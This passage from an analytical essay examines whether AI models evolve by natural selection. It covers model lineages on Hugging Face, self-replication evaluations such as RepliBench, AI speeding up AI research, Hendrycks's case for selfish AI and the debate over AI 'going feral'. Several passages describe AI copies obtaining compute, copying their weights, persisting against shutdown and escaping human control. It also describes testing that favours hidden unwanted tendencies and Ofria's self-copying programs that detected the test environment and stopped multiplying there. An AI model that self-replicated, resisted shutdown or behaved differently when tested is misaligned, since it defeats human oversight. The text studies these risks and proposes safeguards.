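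Developers also plan their changes. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such changes Lamarckian, because engineers see where a model fails and design an improvement for the next one. Good ideas also spread between companies whose models don't descend from one another. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be random, so planned changes can still be subject to selection. But selection explains less of the improvement when changes are planned. If an engineer's first attempt fixes a fault, the engineer has improved the model without any worse variants having to die out.

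A model trained from scratch inherits no weights from earlier models, but a company may still reuse most of the recipe, meaning the design, the code and the choice of data. The same paper simulated selection on a recipe, using very small language models. The heritable trait was the share of the training text that consisted of program code with its brackets intact, and models succeeded if they could tell correct code from code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. A recipe can therefore evolve, but it is passed on as instructions for making models rather than as weights.

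### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence on how AI models descend from one another comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collects the site's records of 1.86 million models. Many records name the model the developer started from, so the researchers could link them into family trees.

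One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. The original had 18 children. Five were fine-tuned and the rest were quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

The team measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, not their weights. Each model's metadata is a short text listing details such as its license, languages and task. Two models counted as similar if their texts shared many terms, especially rare ones. The team then compared pairs of relatives from the fine-tuning trees, leaving out merged and quantized models.

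Related models were more alike than random pairs, and the resemblance weakened as the number of generations between them grew. Bourrat and colleagues define heritability as how much more offspring resemble their parents than the rest of the population. By that definition, the traits in the metadata are heritable.

Sibling models, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child kept a random 90% of its parent's traits, it would share 90% with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling, apart from changes that happened to coincide. The siblings must therefore have changed in similar ways. For example, a model may support many languages while most of its fine-tuned children list only English.

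The changes had clear directions:

- Licenses differed between parent and child in 15% of cases. Of these changes, 84% fit a single ordering, which runs broadly from restrictive licenses to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.
- Tasks differed in 23% of cases, and 95% of these changes fit a single ordering.
- Children supported fewer languages, and support drifted toward English.
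- Documentation shrank to about half the length of the parent's.

Some of the resemblance may come from automatically generated documentation. About 30% of derived models have documentation labeled as such, and software that fills in the same phrases for every fine-tuned model will make siblings look alike. A license is also a poor analogue for a gene, because a developer can change it without changing the weights.

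### Inheritance without proof of selection

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the environment, such as demand for English-language products. That is plausible, but pressure on developers can spread a trait without any selection among models. Suppose every model has one child, and one developer in seven replaces a restrictive license with a permissive one. Permissive licenses will spread, even though no model has more descendants than any other. To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to show that models with a certain trait have more descendants because of it.

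*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same dataset to track a trait closer to what a model can do: whether it works with both images and text. Among the fine-tuned children of image-and-text models, 66% were also labeled as image-and-text models, compared with 0.2% (50 of 22,928) of the children of models that only generated text. This is much stronger evidence of inheritance than a shared license, though it still relies on labels that developers supply.

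Cebrian also found that a few parents had a very large share of the offspring. Of the fine-tuning links between image-and-text models, 28% led back to a single parent, and 49% to the top three. Selection needs such differences in number of offspring, but an early release, good documentation or a well-known developer could also produce them.

About 60% of the image-and-text models had no recorded parent. Cebrian treats them as founders of new lineages, but many models of this kind reuse an existing language model, so some of these founders probably have unrecorded parents. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face doesn't verify parentage and that over 60% of its models don't document any.

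Comparing models' weights can fill some of these gaps. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a score that compares the weights of two models of compatible design. In tests on small networks and the language model GPT-2, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged and quantized descendants from models with independent origins. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three related to LLaMA-2 and seven that were not. Distilled models counted as unrelated, since they inherit behavior without weights. A family tree built from weights would be more reliable than one built from labels, but it would miss descent through distillation.

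### The level at which models reproduce

Lineages of shared model files have Darwinian-like properties. The files are separate whether or not an observer groups them, unlike Williams's herds. They vary, some have far more descendants than others, and fine-tuned descendants inherit their parents' weights. The least certain part is how much of the difference in success comes from the models' own traits. The properties are not fully Darwinian, because people and their computers produce them. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) similarly argues that a single trained model can't generate variation by itself.

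*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes current language models differently, as "persistence without descent". In Rainey's view, companies retrain and update the models, so improvements accumulate, but the models don't reproduce independently. This description fits a product that a company keeps under one name while replacing each version with the next. It fits shared model files less well, because a parent model and hundreds of its children can exist side by side. Those models don't reproduce independently either, but Darwinian-like properties don't require independent reproduction.

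Instances of one model are not a population that can evolve by natural selection, because they have no heritable differences. When a company trains each successor from scratch, the unit that has descendants is the training recipe rather than the model alone, and the company's code, data and staff carry that recipe forward.

The comparison with patches also fails for a model's parts, because the cells in a patch already reproduce, while a model's weights don't copy themselves or compete to leave more copies. A model is more like Spiegelman's RNA, which needed an enzyme to copy it. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* uses the term "scaffolded reproducer" for anything, such as a gene or a virus, that relies on reproductive machinery other than its own. The term applies even to the language models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which copy themselves but need surrounding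 software to run and train them.

If AI models came to control their own copying, the change would differ from the one in Rainey's vials. The bacteria could already divide but lacked a way to reproduce as a group. A model would have to take over the copying of its own weights, which people and their computers have done from the start.

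## What would have to change for AI systems to direct their own reproduction

The bacteria in Rainey's vials took over the production of the cells that found new mats, while the experimenters went on doing everything else. An AI model could likewise take over some parts of its reproduction and not others. Five parts matter most:

| Function | Who normally performs it | What a self-directed model would have to do |
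|---|---|---|
| Getting computing power | Companies buy or rent chips | Obtain machines to run on |
| Copying weights | Engineers and their software | Put a working copy on another machine |
| Making changed versions | Developers, with growing help from AI | Alter or retrain its successors |
| Choosing among versions | Developers and users | Pick which versions get more copies, or let the versions compete |
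| Keeping copies running | Companies that operate data centers | Keep copies going despite faults and attempts to stop them |

Safety researchers usually test only for self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this as putting a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. The copy has to include the weights, the program around them and the software they run on. Evolution would also require copies that differ from the original.

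### Finding machines, copying and staying there

RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests cover obtaining computing power, obtaining model weights, copying the weights onto new machines and remaining on those machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

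Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. The tests also simplify what a model would face outside the laboratory, where it would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages and couldn't retry, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. At that point the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

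*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies from 2025. It rated work by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own, and the RepliBench paper as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study showed a model replicating for any length of time without human help.

Models have improved since those studies. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified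 test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Some models can now complete the whole process of replication as well as its separate steps, at least in simplified tests. It is much less certain how long the copies would last. A replicator of this kind might take days to double, but it could not be shut down from any central point.

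Other tests give an agent an ordinary job in which extra copies of itself happen to be useful. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents manage a realistic computer cluster and have to spread its workload or keep a service available, while the evaluators record how many copies they create. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a harsher case, in which an automatic process keeps cutting back the services an agent is running. These tests come closer to how a model might start copying itself at work because nobody has to ask for copies, though people still choose the job and provide the cluster.

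### Making and choosing new versions

AI has made more progress in practice toward producing successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

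That figure rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

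METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the work. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then on a simple additive reading AI accounts for about 40% of the present pace. The rest comes from people, computing power and everything else that drove progress before.

Even so, the researchers must be getting a lot of help. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' work. Suppose more computing power and better methods each used to add one unit of progress per year. To double the total to four units while computing power still adds one, methods have to add three. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, tripling the rate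 with no extra computing power takes nine times as much work (three squared).

Cotra also accounts for good ideas getting harder to find and estimates roughly a tenfold speedup of the researchers, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. Kwa (2026) instead starts from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with that reasoning.

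None of these numbers measures who decides what to build. A researcher who works ten times as fast can still choose every experiment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also about speed. A company would cross it by observing or expecting progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause, and people could still be approving every release.

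In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, a coding agent edits its own program, and the changed agent then attempts programming tasks. Agents that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks parents for the next round, favoring those with high scores. The best agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

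This is a real evolutionary process, with variation, inheritance and differences in the number of offspring. But the agents changed only the program around the language model, not the model's weights. Zhang's team also chose the benchmark, supplied the computers and started the run. Selection was automatic, as it is in a machine that sorts fluorescent spores, but in both cases people had set the criterion.

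### Copying on request, delegation and internalization

The replication tests mostly show what a model can do when told to. A company could go further and delegate replication to an agent, for example by letting it rent machines and start copies of itself when demand rises. The agent would then perform several of the five functions, but the company would still pay the bills and could withdraw permission.

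For selection to internalize reproduction, models would have to differ in how much of their own reproduction they perform, those that perform more would have to leave more descendants for that reason, and the descendants would have to inherit the difference. In the bacteria, switching between forms met these conditions.

Rising scores on replication tests don't show that selection for self-copying has begun. A developer who trains a model to write software and manage servers also gives it most of the skills needed to copy a file to another machine, without anyone selecting for copying. This resembles the co-option of cell death in snowflake yeast. The ability could therefore be well developed before selection for self-copying begins, so a population of self-copying models might not need a long period of evolution first.

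*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also distinguishes a self-copying agent that people release deliberately from one that starts copying itself on its own initiative. This distinction matters a great deal for assigning blame and preventing the first release, but less for deciding whether reproduction has become internal. If someone released such an agent and then lost all control over it, later copies would no longer depend on that person.

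### The three conditions applied to AI

Doulcier's team identified three conditions under which a trait can outlast the scaffold that favored it. For AI, the scaffold is the copying that people and companies do, and the trait is that a model carries out its own reproduction. For cells, whether a trait persists and whether reproduction becomes internal were separate questions. For AI they are the same question, because if models kept reproducing after people stopped copying them, their reproduction would have become internal. No experiment has applied the three conditions to AI, so conclusions about how they apply are inferences.

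The first condition requires both the old state and the new one to be stable without the scaffold. A model that relies on people has no descendants once people stop copying it, so only the self-directed state could last, and only if copies survive long enough to replace themselves. Suppose each copy starts a new one every four days on average, and faults or defenders remove it after three days. Each copy then leaves 0.75 new copies on average, and a thousand copies shrink to about 56 after ten generations. If copies lasted five days instead, a thousand would grow to about 9,300.

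If a population of self-copying AI systems could maintain its numbers, it would be hard for selection to remove the ability to self-copy, because a copy that lost it would leave no descendants. But it is doubtful that a population could maintain its numbers. Neither the studies in the October 2026 review nor the simplified tests by Zhou and Freeman show that copies could do so for long while people tried to remove them. The copies would also run on machines that people build, power and repair, which would give people many ways to end their reproduction. That dependence alone wouldn't make their reproduction external, since a pathogen depends on its hosts in a similar way.

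The second condition is that dependence on the scaffold must be unstable while the scaffold is still in place. AI differs most from the bacteria here. A bacterial lineage that failed to switch in time died out, but a model that can't copy itself is at no disadvantage, because its developer copies it anyway.

Selection by people may even favor dependence, as it did in crops. Wild wheat scatters its grain when ripe. Early farmers collected more grain from plants that held on to it, so sowing grain from the harvest made those plants more common. The resulting wheat needs people to sow it. Customers choose AI models for useful answers and low prices. A model that used computing power to make copies nobody had asked for would cost more to run, and its developer would probably withdraw it.

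However, companies also want agents that need little supervision, and an agent that can find machines, restart itself after a fault and start copies when needed saves its owner work. By choosing such agents, customers could spread most of the skills for self-copying. The agents would still depend on people choosing them, as crops do, even if they had the skills to reproduce on their own.

Models' dependence on people to copy them would become unstable if models had to provide for themselves or disappear. Suppose a company let thousands of agents earn money for their own computing power, shut down those that couldn't pay, and let the successful ones replace them with modified copies of themselves. This would be much closer to the bacterial regime. The company would have set up the competition but would no longer choose which agents reproduced. An agent that waited for people to copy it would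 have no descendants, and any inherited change that made an agent better at obtaining machines or keeping copies running would spread.

The third condition is that the scaffold lasts until the population would no longer revert without it. Evolution by small random changes can take a long time. The red and blue collectives needed thousands of generations to reach their target color, while the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face has only five.

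Developers, however, aren't limited to small random changes. They can build an agent that performs all five functions at once, even if an agent that performed only two or three would have no advantage. A fitness valley that would hold up a population of cells for thousands of generations therefore needn't stop them. So for AI, how long the scaffold lasts matters less than what it rewards. Wheat, for example, has not become better at reproducing without farmers, though they have sown it for about ten thousand years.

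The second of the three conditions is the most clearly unmet today. It's also the one companies could change fastest, because it depends on the rules under which they let agents run.

### Hendrycks and the case for selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI systems and favor selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticizing it. In their summary, AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because there are many of them, they differ in how successful they are, and developers keep and copy some of their features. Natural selection usually produces creatures that look after themselves and compete for resources, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who return favors. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances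 would hold between people and much more capable AI.

In his account, people will gradually give up control because companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't. He also expects that the most effective agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, and that rivals will adopt them anyway.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them, since they vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many puppies they have, and breeders have used this to produce obedient and gentle animals. A dog that attacks people is often put down or kept from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, but draws a conclusion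 that holds only for blind selection.

Their criterion for domestication is control of reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. They note that GPT-4 didn't bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. METR's findings complicate this example, since AI now does a good deal of the work on its successors. But their argument depends on who decides which systems to make, not on who does the work.

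Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI weapons for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue only against the idea that selfishness will arise by default.

Hendrycks's point about competition needs a separate answer, because competing companies can produce results that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer under competition because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to early predictions.

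They concede that AI differs from both technologies. It has far more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and its workings are harder to understand. They don't think either difference makes selection blind, since breeders managed for millennia without knowing about DNA. That is fair for visible traits. Breeders could see whether a dog bit people, and passengers hear about crashes, but a customer can't easily see whether a model would seek resources in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

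Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, that a capable AI might understand what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, the deception would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and responding.

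Testing can favor hidden traits without any prior motive, though. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions. Ten have an unwanted tendency that tests detect, and five have the same tendency in a form that tests miss. Rejecting the ten leaves 90 versions, including the five with the hidden form. If the developer builds the next versions from these 90 and repeats the process, the tendency may become harder to find even as it becomes rarer. This weakens the comparison with dogs, but it falls well short of Hendrycks's conclusion because nothing in the example makes the tendency more common.

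Hendrycks's prediction would gain support if, among otherwise similar models, those that resisted shutdown or gathered more resources had more descendants because of those traits, even while developers were trying to remove them. A deceptive model that spread only because it was popular wouldn't be enough. If developers kept retraining or withdrawing models that resisted shutdown or gathered resources, and the lineages of those models shrank, that would support Boudry and Friederich's view. The strongest evidence against their view would be a lineage that kept spreading after its developer and the owners of the machines it ran on had tried to stop it.

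### Evolvable AI and going feral

In an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry list developments that could lead to open-ended evolution in AI, including automated searches for better models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that set their own rewards or deploy themselves. They suggest that evolvable AI could be a new major transition in evolution, a possible "Life 2.0". Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says the team thinks AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon.

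Müller and colleagues are closer to Boudry and Friederich than their exchange suggests. Boudry writes in Quillette (2026) that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in software as well as in living things. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they competed and reproduced without human supervision. They call this "going feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes. The two sides still disagree about how near AI is to escaping that control.

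They also differ over the exchange of traits between lineages. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria without having the right mutation themselves. Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could go further by predicting what it needs in order to replicate and survive, then finding code that does it. Boudry and Friederich think so much borrowing tangles the lines of descent, which weakens natural selection.

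When lineages borrow traits from one another, a useful trait spreads quickly, but the lineage where it arose gets less of the benefit, as in the bacterial lineages that Rose and colleagues mixed. Feral models that freely copied code from one another might therefore adapt quickly as a population without any one lineage becoming a well-defined unit of selection.

An escaped model that copied itself could evolve only if its copies differed in ways they passed on. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they spread without mutating. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so an escaped model's copies would probably be identical unless it altered them. Changing the program around the weights, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, takes far less computing power than retraining a large model. The first inherited differences among escaped copies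 might therefore arise in their programs and instructions rather than in their weights.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that feral AI would evolve blindly even then, because an intelligent system could plan its own successors, and a superintelligent one would have little reason to leave its future to trial and error. This argument works best for a single system that controls all its copies. If thousands of separate copies each planned their own successors, their plans would differ, and the plans that led to the most copies would become the most common. The population as a whole could then lack foresight even though each copy planned ahead, as happens with competing companies.

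To show that evolvable AI had arrived, researchers would need to find a population of copies that nobody was selecting, with inherited differences that affected how many copies each one made. They would have to trace descent through weights or program code, because copies of the same model look alike whether they come from one another or from a file that someone keeps uploading. They would also have to rule out that someone was restarting the copies that failed. Rainey's bacteria depended on this kind of replacement, but an observer who saw only the vials could have thought the bacteria sustained themselves.

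Müller and colleagues would rather prevent such a population than study it. They propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception and loss of control. The first would keep people in control of copying models. The last would matter even if people lost control of some copying, because it affects which models have descendants while people are still choosing.

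## Humans and AI systems as one reproducing unit

An AI system that never copies itself could still become part of something that reproduces. Mitochondria, for example, pass from mother to offspring in the egg. If children regularly inherited their parents' AI systems, each person and their AI system would form a composite that has offspring, although only the person could reproduce unaided.

### Devices that pass from parent to child

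Rainey proposed this in 2023 as a rule that a society might impose. Everyone would have to carry an AI device, and the contents of a parent's device would go onto a new device for each child. A device that has learned from its owner for years differs from other people's devices, and the child's device would start with those differences. Human-device pairs would therefore vary, and new pairs would resemble their parent pairs. If a device's contents also affected how many children its owner had, the pairs would meet Lewontin's three conditions.

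The rule is a scaffold in the same sense as the reeds. Some steps in the argument have much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People vary, reproduce and resemble their parents | Well established |
| Devices differ because they learn from their owners | Reasonable, if they keep what they learn |
| Children's devices resemble their parents' | The rule ensures it |
| The contents affect how many children people have | Argued from examples, not measured |
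| Selection makes people more dependent on their devices | Expected, not shown |
| The pairs stop needing the rule | Expected to follow from dependence |

Rainey acknowledges that people wouldn't fully depend on their devices at first, though the devices would depend on people. He expects selection on the pairs to change this rapidly, and cites the red and green bacteria and the simulations of the developmental corrector. Neither is good evidence for this. The bacterial experiment didn't test for dependence, and in the simulations either color could have lived without the other even after thousands of generations. Jeon's amoebae, which came to need their bacteria within a few years, are a better precedent, but amoebae have far shorter generations than people.

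Dependence on AI also wouldn't be enough to replace the law. If people could no longer manage without AI and the government repealed the law, parents would still give their children AI systems, but any good system would do, with or without the parents' data. The pairs would have internalized inheritance only if parents kept copying their own data voluntarily and children kept using it. Copying by a parent would count as internal because the parent is part of the composite.

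Rainey considers the objection that people have always made tools, such as hammers, that affect their survival and change over time. He replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, while AI learns and reacts immediately, so people and AI could adapt to each other quickly. This may explain why AI would change faster than hammers, but not why AI and its owner would form a unit of selection. Under a strict enough rule, families with inherited hammers would meet the same three conditions if the hammers affected how many children they had, so the argument depends mostly on the rule.

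### AI that coordinates many people

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argued that as people and AI rely on each other more, they could come to function as one evolutionary individual. AI would handle information, and people would supply energy and reproduction. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists three early signs that they point to:

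- AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education.
- People train AI, which in turn changes how people behave.
- People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it harder to function without it.

These are signs of influence and dependence, but none of them means that a human-AI composite has offspring. If one AI system coordinated a billion people, together they would form only one composite, and natural selection requires a population of composites.

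*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) is a response to Rainey and Hochberg that supplements their argument. Shi asks when a person and an AI system would think as one, and argues that dependence isn't enough, since a driver may be unable to manage without a navigation system that is still only an outside aid. In the strongest form of integration Shi describes, the person and the AI would jointly maintain and revise a record of events that both use in many kinds of task. Nobody has shown that this exists. Shi treats the evolutionary question as separate, because a composite could be a unit of selection without thinking as one, or the reverse. How closely people work with AI is therefore a poor measure of how near they are to a transition in individuality.

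### Three routes

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey considers how a tool could become part of an individual. The ancestors of mitochondria came from outside the host's lineage, but people make AI themselves. Rainey calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces something new from within and then passes it on as part of its offspring.

Most things that lineages produce don't become part of a new reproducing unit. Language and tools, for example, have changed human evolution without doing so. Some cancers have instead become separate lineages. The facial tumors of Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells and now spread from devil to devil. In the bacterial mats, by contrast, cheats arose inside the group and then became its means of reproduction.

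Rainey describes three routes by which AI might become involved in a transition:

| Route | How the AI continues | Does the composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Companies retrain and update it | No |
| Replicating AI | It forms lineages of its own, which enter partnerships with people | It could, as hosts and symbionts do |
| AI inherited through upbringing | Parents pass it to their children with what it has learned | Yes, if the inheritance is reliable |

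Rainey places current language models on the persistent route, along with the kind of system he and Hochberg described. Such AI could act as a scaffold by changing which people have children. In an extreme case, institutions might allow people to reproduce only together with a particular AI system. But Rainey says this falls short of full individuality if the composite itself does not reproduce. The 2026 paper is more cautious than the 2025 paper.

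The replicating route requires AI that reproduces and evolves, and the interests of such AI could conflict with those of its human partners. In an essay for general readers, Rainey (2023) describes how hard such lineages might be to control. The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with small programs, far simpler than current AI, that copied themselves and mutated. He moved each mutant into a test environment and eliminated any that multiplied faster than its parent. Mutants soon appeared that detected the test environment, stopped multiplying while they were in it and resumed afterward.

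Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) disagree with Boudry about how close AI is to evolving in this way. In *Reply to Boudry*, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. That is an argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that such AI is near.

The device rule is an example of the third route, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He contrasts inherited AI with a beaver's dam, which may outlast the beavers that built it but typically remains part of their environment. Each family would have its own version of the inherited AI, and the children would grow up with it.

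Rainey calls the whole analysis speculative. His paper sets out the conditions for a transition, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out that the paper does not predict one. *Cognition spaces* (2026) also raises the possibility that human-AI pairs could become a unit of selection, but only over long timescales.

### Human generations and model releases

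A rough calculation shows how long those timescales might be. Suppose devices pass only from mothers to their children, and one version of the contents leads to more daughters than the rest. If its advantage is s, the ratio of mothers with this version to mothers without it is multiplied by 1 + s every generation. To go from 1% of mothers to 99%, the ratio has to increase 9,801-fold, which takes this many generations:

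ln(9,801)/ln(1 + s)

With 25 years per generation, the results are:

| Extra daughters per mother | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 96 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 23 | 570 |
| 100% | 13 | 330 |

These figures are for the spread of a single variant, and a transition would probably need many variants. Hammerschmidt's bacteria adapted within ten generations of mats, but most of their lineages died out in each generation, and selection on human families is far weaker than that.

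AI models change much faster. If a company replaces its model once a year, a family's AI will go through 25 models in one human generation and about 2,400 in the time it takes a variant with a 10% advantage to spread. Rainey anticipates part of this problem in his essay, where he says that devices and operating systems can change quickly as long as what the algorithms have learned reaches the children.

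That may be difficult over so many changes. If each new model preserves 95% of what distinguishes one family's AI from another's, only 28% will be left after 25 replacements. A family could avoid some of this loss by keeping its data as plain text, which computers can copy perfectly, but a new model might respond to the same text differently.

Because of this difference in pace, AI would do most of the adapting at first. People can also come to depend on AI within a lifetime by never learning a skill that it performs for them. Parents without the skill can't teach it, so the dependence may pass to their children. This doesn't require genetic change or some people having more children than others, and it could be undone if someone else taught the children the skill.

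### Switching between AI systems

People can also get AI from sources other than their parents. Rainey says that people and the microbes that live in and on them would evolve as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and none from anyone else later. The same condition should apply to AI. If one person in five replaced their inherited data with someone else's in each generation, only about 11% of family lines would still have the original combination after ten generations.

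The device rule would therefore have to require copying and also stop people from switching to another AI system later, or at least make switching rare. Governments and religious groups could interfere too, as Rainey fears. If a government wrote the same instructions into every device, the pairs would become more alike and selection would have less variation to act on.

Today many people use the same few models, so differences between composites must come mainly from the people and their stored data. A model's success also depends on customers' choices, not on whether those customers have children. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) notes that choosing one company's model brings that company revenue and helps its models spread.

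This could make the interests of people and AI conflict. Suppose an AI companion takes up so much of its users' time that they have half as many children as other people, but each user persuades three friends to try it. The companion will spread even though it reduces its users' reproduction. In the model by Uchiumi and colleagues, selection for sparing the host was likewise weaker when symbionts could easily infect new hosts.

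Dependence on AI could also spread without dependent people having more children. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares people who use AI for suggestions with people who let it produce most of their work. In its simulations of cultural evolution, the second group prevails when selection acts on individuals, even though it reduces cultural variation more. Such a habit could spread within about one human generation. If 10% of the remaining non-users adopted it each year, its share of the population would rise from 1% to 93% in 25 years.

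The link between AI use and number of children is the least certain part of the proposal. Rainey points out that apps affect health, travel and the choice of partner, all of which could influence how many children people have, but he does not estimate the effect. Models of human-AI coevolution that take this effect as given cannot provide an estimate either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) acknowledges that it specifies how AI activity affects human reproduction instead of deriving this from an economic model.

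### Companies that found new companies

Companies could go through generations much faster than families. Companies are separate from one another, vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they don't ordinarily reproduce. He suggests that AI could change this. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting and hire people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and competition could favor the types of company that left the most successors.

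Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna with ideas behind this example. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt explains that companies rarely replicate today because training people and transferring an organization's structure are expensive. AI agents could make both much cheaper. Schönfeldt describes these results as preliminary.

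If each generation lasted two years, a type of company that left 50% more successors than its rivals would go from 1% of companies to 99% in about 45 years, compared with about 570 years for a type of family with the same advantage. Success is also likely to vary more among companies than among families.

However, it is often unclear which company is the parent, because companies hire from one another, buy the same software and imitate their competitors. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) notes that institutional knowledge passes between organizations as well as from one generation to the next. If each new company takes 60% of its distinctive routines from its founder and the rest from the industry, only 22% of the original company's routines will remain after three generations.

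A new company would inherit the AI system and its stored routines from its parent, but would hire its staff from the general population. The staff would therefore be less like mitochondria, which a cell passes on, and more like something a cell takes from its surroundings. Rainey expects that such companies would select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. That could change working life a great deal without changing which people have children.

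There are broader doubts about treating any human group as an individual. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares human societies with the outcomes of earlier transitions:

1. People belong to many overlapping groups, such as families, clubs and professions, so the boundaries of any one group are weak.
2. Societies mostly succeed by lasting or growing. They seldom leave many offspring societies, which is how selection normally builds complex adaptations.
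3. People can change roles. A firefighter may become a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell.
4. Parts of a new individual tend to become simpler, as mitochondria did when they lost most of their genes. Human anatomy shows no comparable loss.

McShea's second reason applies well to companies, which usually get bigger when they succeed. A company that grows from 100 employees to 1,000 can still have a single set of routines, whereas ten companies of 100 could try ten different sets at once.

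In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) considers this the most important of the four and argues that a group can't be an evolutionary individual unless it reproduces autonomously. He also draws on Kim Sterelny's point that people learn from many others, which leaves cultural traits without a clear parent.

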